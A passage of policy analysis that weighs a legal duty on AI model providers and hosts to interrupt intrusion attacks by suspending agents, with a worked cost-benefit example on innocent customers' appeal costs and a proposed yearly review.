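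The second step is harder for intrusion, because an ordinary attack needs no input that is really scarce. An operator can combine an open-weight model with a cheap server. The exception is an attack that needs the newest abilities, which only a few closed models have. A duty on model providers and hosts therefore has to rest mainly on their ability to interrupt an attack in progress.

Suppose providers and hosts suspend 1,000 agents in a year, and 20 of them are carrying out attacks that would each cost the victim $500,000. If half of those attackers start again elsewhere, the suspensions prevent $5 million of harm. The other 980 customers are innocent. If an appeal takes a few hours and costs each of them $2,000, they lose about $2 million in total. If it takes two weeks and costs each of them $20,000, they lose $19.6 million, and the public would be better off without the duty.

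An intrusion duty should be reviewed after a year, because each new open-weight model changes how easily attackers can do without a provider. The review should measure how many attacks the gatekeepers interrupted before any data left the victim's network, and how many of the attackers were attacking again the following week.
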